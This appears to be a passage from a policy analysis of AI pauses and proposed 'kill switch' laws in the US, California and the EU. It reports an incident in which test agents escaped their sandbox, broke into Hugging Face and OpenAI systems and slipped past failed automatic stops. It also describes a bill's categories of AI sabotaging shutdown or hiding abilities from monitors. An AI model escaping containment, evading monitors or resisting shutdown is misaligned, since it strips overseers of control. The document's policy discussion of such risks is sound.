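| Early August: OpenAI pauses some Astra work | Possible Critical hacking ability | Prior rule |
| August: OpenAI stops some training for two weeks | The breach and Astra's ability | Mostly judgement |
| September: OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | An automatic stop that failed | Judgement |
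| November: Anthropic delays its next model | No particular incident | Judgement |

The two-week pause counts as mostly a judgement call because it covered more than Astra and because OpenAI wrote that it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The company plans to revise the framework to cover the conditions in which it trains and tests its models, as well as what they can do.

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. Three months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that training of the next model would start at least six weeks late, in January, so that the company could improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic no longer had a fixed level at which it had to pause,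 so it made this decision at its own discretion. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which gives some support to Anthropic's view that one company achieves little by stopping alone.

Rules still matter, even though judgement explains most of these pauses. OpenAI's three pauses based mainly on judgement all followed a breach or a failed stop, but it also acted on a model that hadn't attacked anyone because its rule required it to.

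### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down completely.

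The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the AI sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the AI does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the AI conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
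- people lose control of the AI, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records, so a shutdown wouldn't destroy the model or the evidence. Officials would then check for themselves that the company had carried out the order, a useful precaution because stops have often failed without anyone noticing.

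The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the Hugging Face breach, which the bill's supporters cite as a reason to pass it, because the breach happened during a test. Lieu and Moran could argue that the test ended once the agents left their sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Some exemption is sensible, since companies would test less if every alarming result could lead to a government order, but it could end when a model affects a system outside the test.

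The loss-of-control condition, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it covers an agent that changes a single safety setting without permission, which may well happen somewhere every day. The order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the secretary would have wide discretion over which incidents to act on.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with the minimum $500 million a year. But $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from the halted model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order would probably worry a large company more than the fine. Under the bill, a company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it hasn't broken the law, so if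 a switch failed when the government needed it, its owner might pay no fine.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It was still in committee in September and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Kennedy's bill, California and Europe

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed in September requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance. Kennedy tried to get around this by asking for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026),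 arguing that senators needed to understand AI regulation better first. The bill is still pending but will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including how to require a kill switch, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order didn't require AI companies to do anything. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. Kuang attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm.

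The recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than the order. They call for independent testing and would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). They also include a standby power to cap automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, once it creates a material risk of catastrophe. This is a government if-then commitment, and officials would decide whether the condition had been met. The campaign group AI Special Session objects that the danger may become clear too late, and wants a cap immediately. All of the recommendations still need legislation. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw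 Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a water supply. The people who oversee these systems must be able to bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The Act doesn't specify any behaviour that should make someone press the button. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for systems like these.

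The Act's other provision concerns general-purpose models, including those behind most AI agents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model in the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion for refusing, as much as 75 days of the largest fines under the American bill. But withdrawing a model from the market doesn't switch it off. OpenAI says the model behind the Hugging Face breach was internal and had never been on the market, so it's unclear whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied. The Commission's AI Office publishes nothing about its use of the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models, so nobody outside the Commission knows whether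 it has done so.

### OpenAI's exchange with Congress

OpenAI says it is working towards a monitoring system with tiered responses, ending in fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, though none of these texts requires one. It repeated this aim to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, who had asked about the July breach. OpenAI hasn't set a date, and no law would penalise it for abandoning the plan or for building a trigger that doesn't work.

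The lawmakers had also asked for the agents' logs, and OpenAI didn't send them. Casar (2026) called its response insufficient. OpenAI had pointed to outside investigations, but Casar objected that it had chosen the investigators, given them six days of supervised access and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out the first weeks of the agents' message board and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. He also listed questions that OpenAI hadn't answered, including:

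- how often its models had reached the internet from tests or training without permission
- whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests, as some reports claimed
- how OpenAI had rated the models involved under its Preparedness Framework, and when.

OpenAI has explained why it held back Astra, which had nothing to do with the breach. Without an answer to Casar's last question, outsiders can't tell whether the framework set any requirements for the models that did break in, or whether OpenAI followed it.

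Outsiders could also use the logs to test triggers. They could replay the agents' actions to see when a proposed rule would have fired, and check OpenAI's claim that its newer monitoring would have raised the alarm a day early. The logs of a hacking test probably contain working attacks and stolen passwords, so OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish everything, but it could still redact them or let congressional staff read them in private. The Kill Switch Act would help, because it would let the homeland security secretary demand documents and would exempt what companies handed over from public-records laws.

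### Should a government hold the switch?

The main argument for a government switch is that companies bear only part of the harm their models could do, so they will sometimes carry on when they should stop. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers see the OpenAI case as evidence that safety can't rest on voluntary commitments alone. A government could also stop several companies at once, which would address Anthropic's worry that a company that pauses alone will fall behind. The Kill Switch Act as written wouldn't do this, because an order goes only to the company that had the incident.

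However, officials know less about a model than its developer does, and they would be slow to act. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident, and three senior officials would then have to confer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside about 30 hours after finding credentials, so a government switch could rarely interrupt an attack like that. It would be more useful afterwards, when a company wants to restart a model before it understands what went wrong, as OpenAI did in early July. The bill is weakest here because it sets no conditions for lifting an order. The secretary could keep a harmless model off for months or let a dangerous one restart the next day.

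A shutdown could also do a lot of damage to people who had nothing to do with the incident. The bill would therefore require the secretary to consider mandating milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential work to an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing these requirements.

Officials might use the shutdown power for political ends or to pressure other countries. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that foreign governments are increasingly wary of Washington's control over the models their citizens use, and that the secretary of state had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch". A French hospital could lose its AI system because of an American order it had no right to appeal. But the White House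 had already imposed abrupt restrictions on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic without such a law. A law that required a report to Congress and allowed an appeal to the courts could restrain officials as well as companies.

The most practical objection is that the switch may not reach every copy. Experts cited by Stan point out that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers build these systems to have no single point of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. A cloud provider may run some copies under contract, and thieves may run others. In July, OpenAI took days to find the last copy of its model, even though it controlled all the machines involved.

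How much this matters depends on who has the missing copies. A contract can require a cloud provider to obey a stop order, and the provider can rehearse it. A stop order can't reach stolen copies, which is why Karnofsky's example emphasizes protecting the weights so heavily. If a company has published the weights for anyone to download, no order can recall them, and the company could only have prevented this by not publishing them. The bill addresses this only slightly, in that it has the secretary consider how companies make their weights available when deciding which models to cover.
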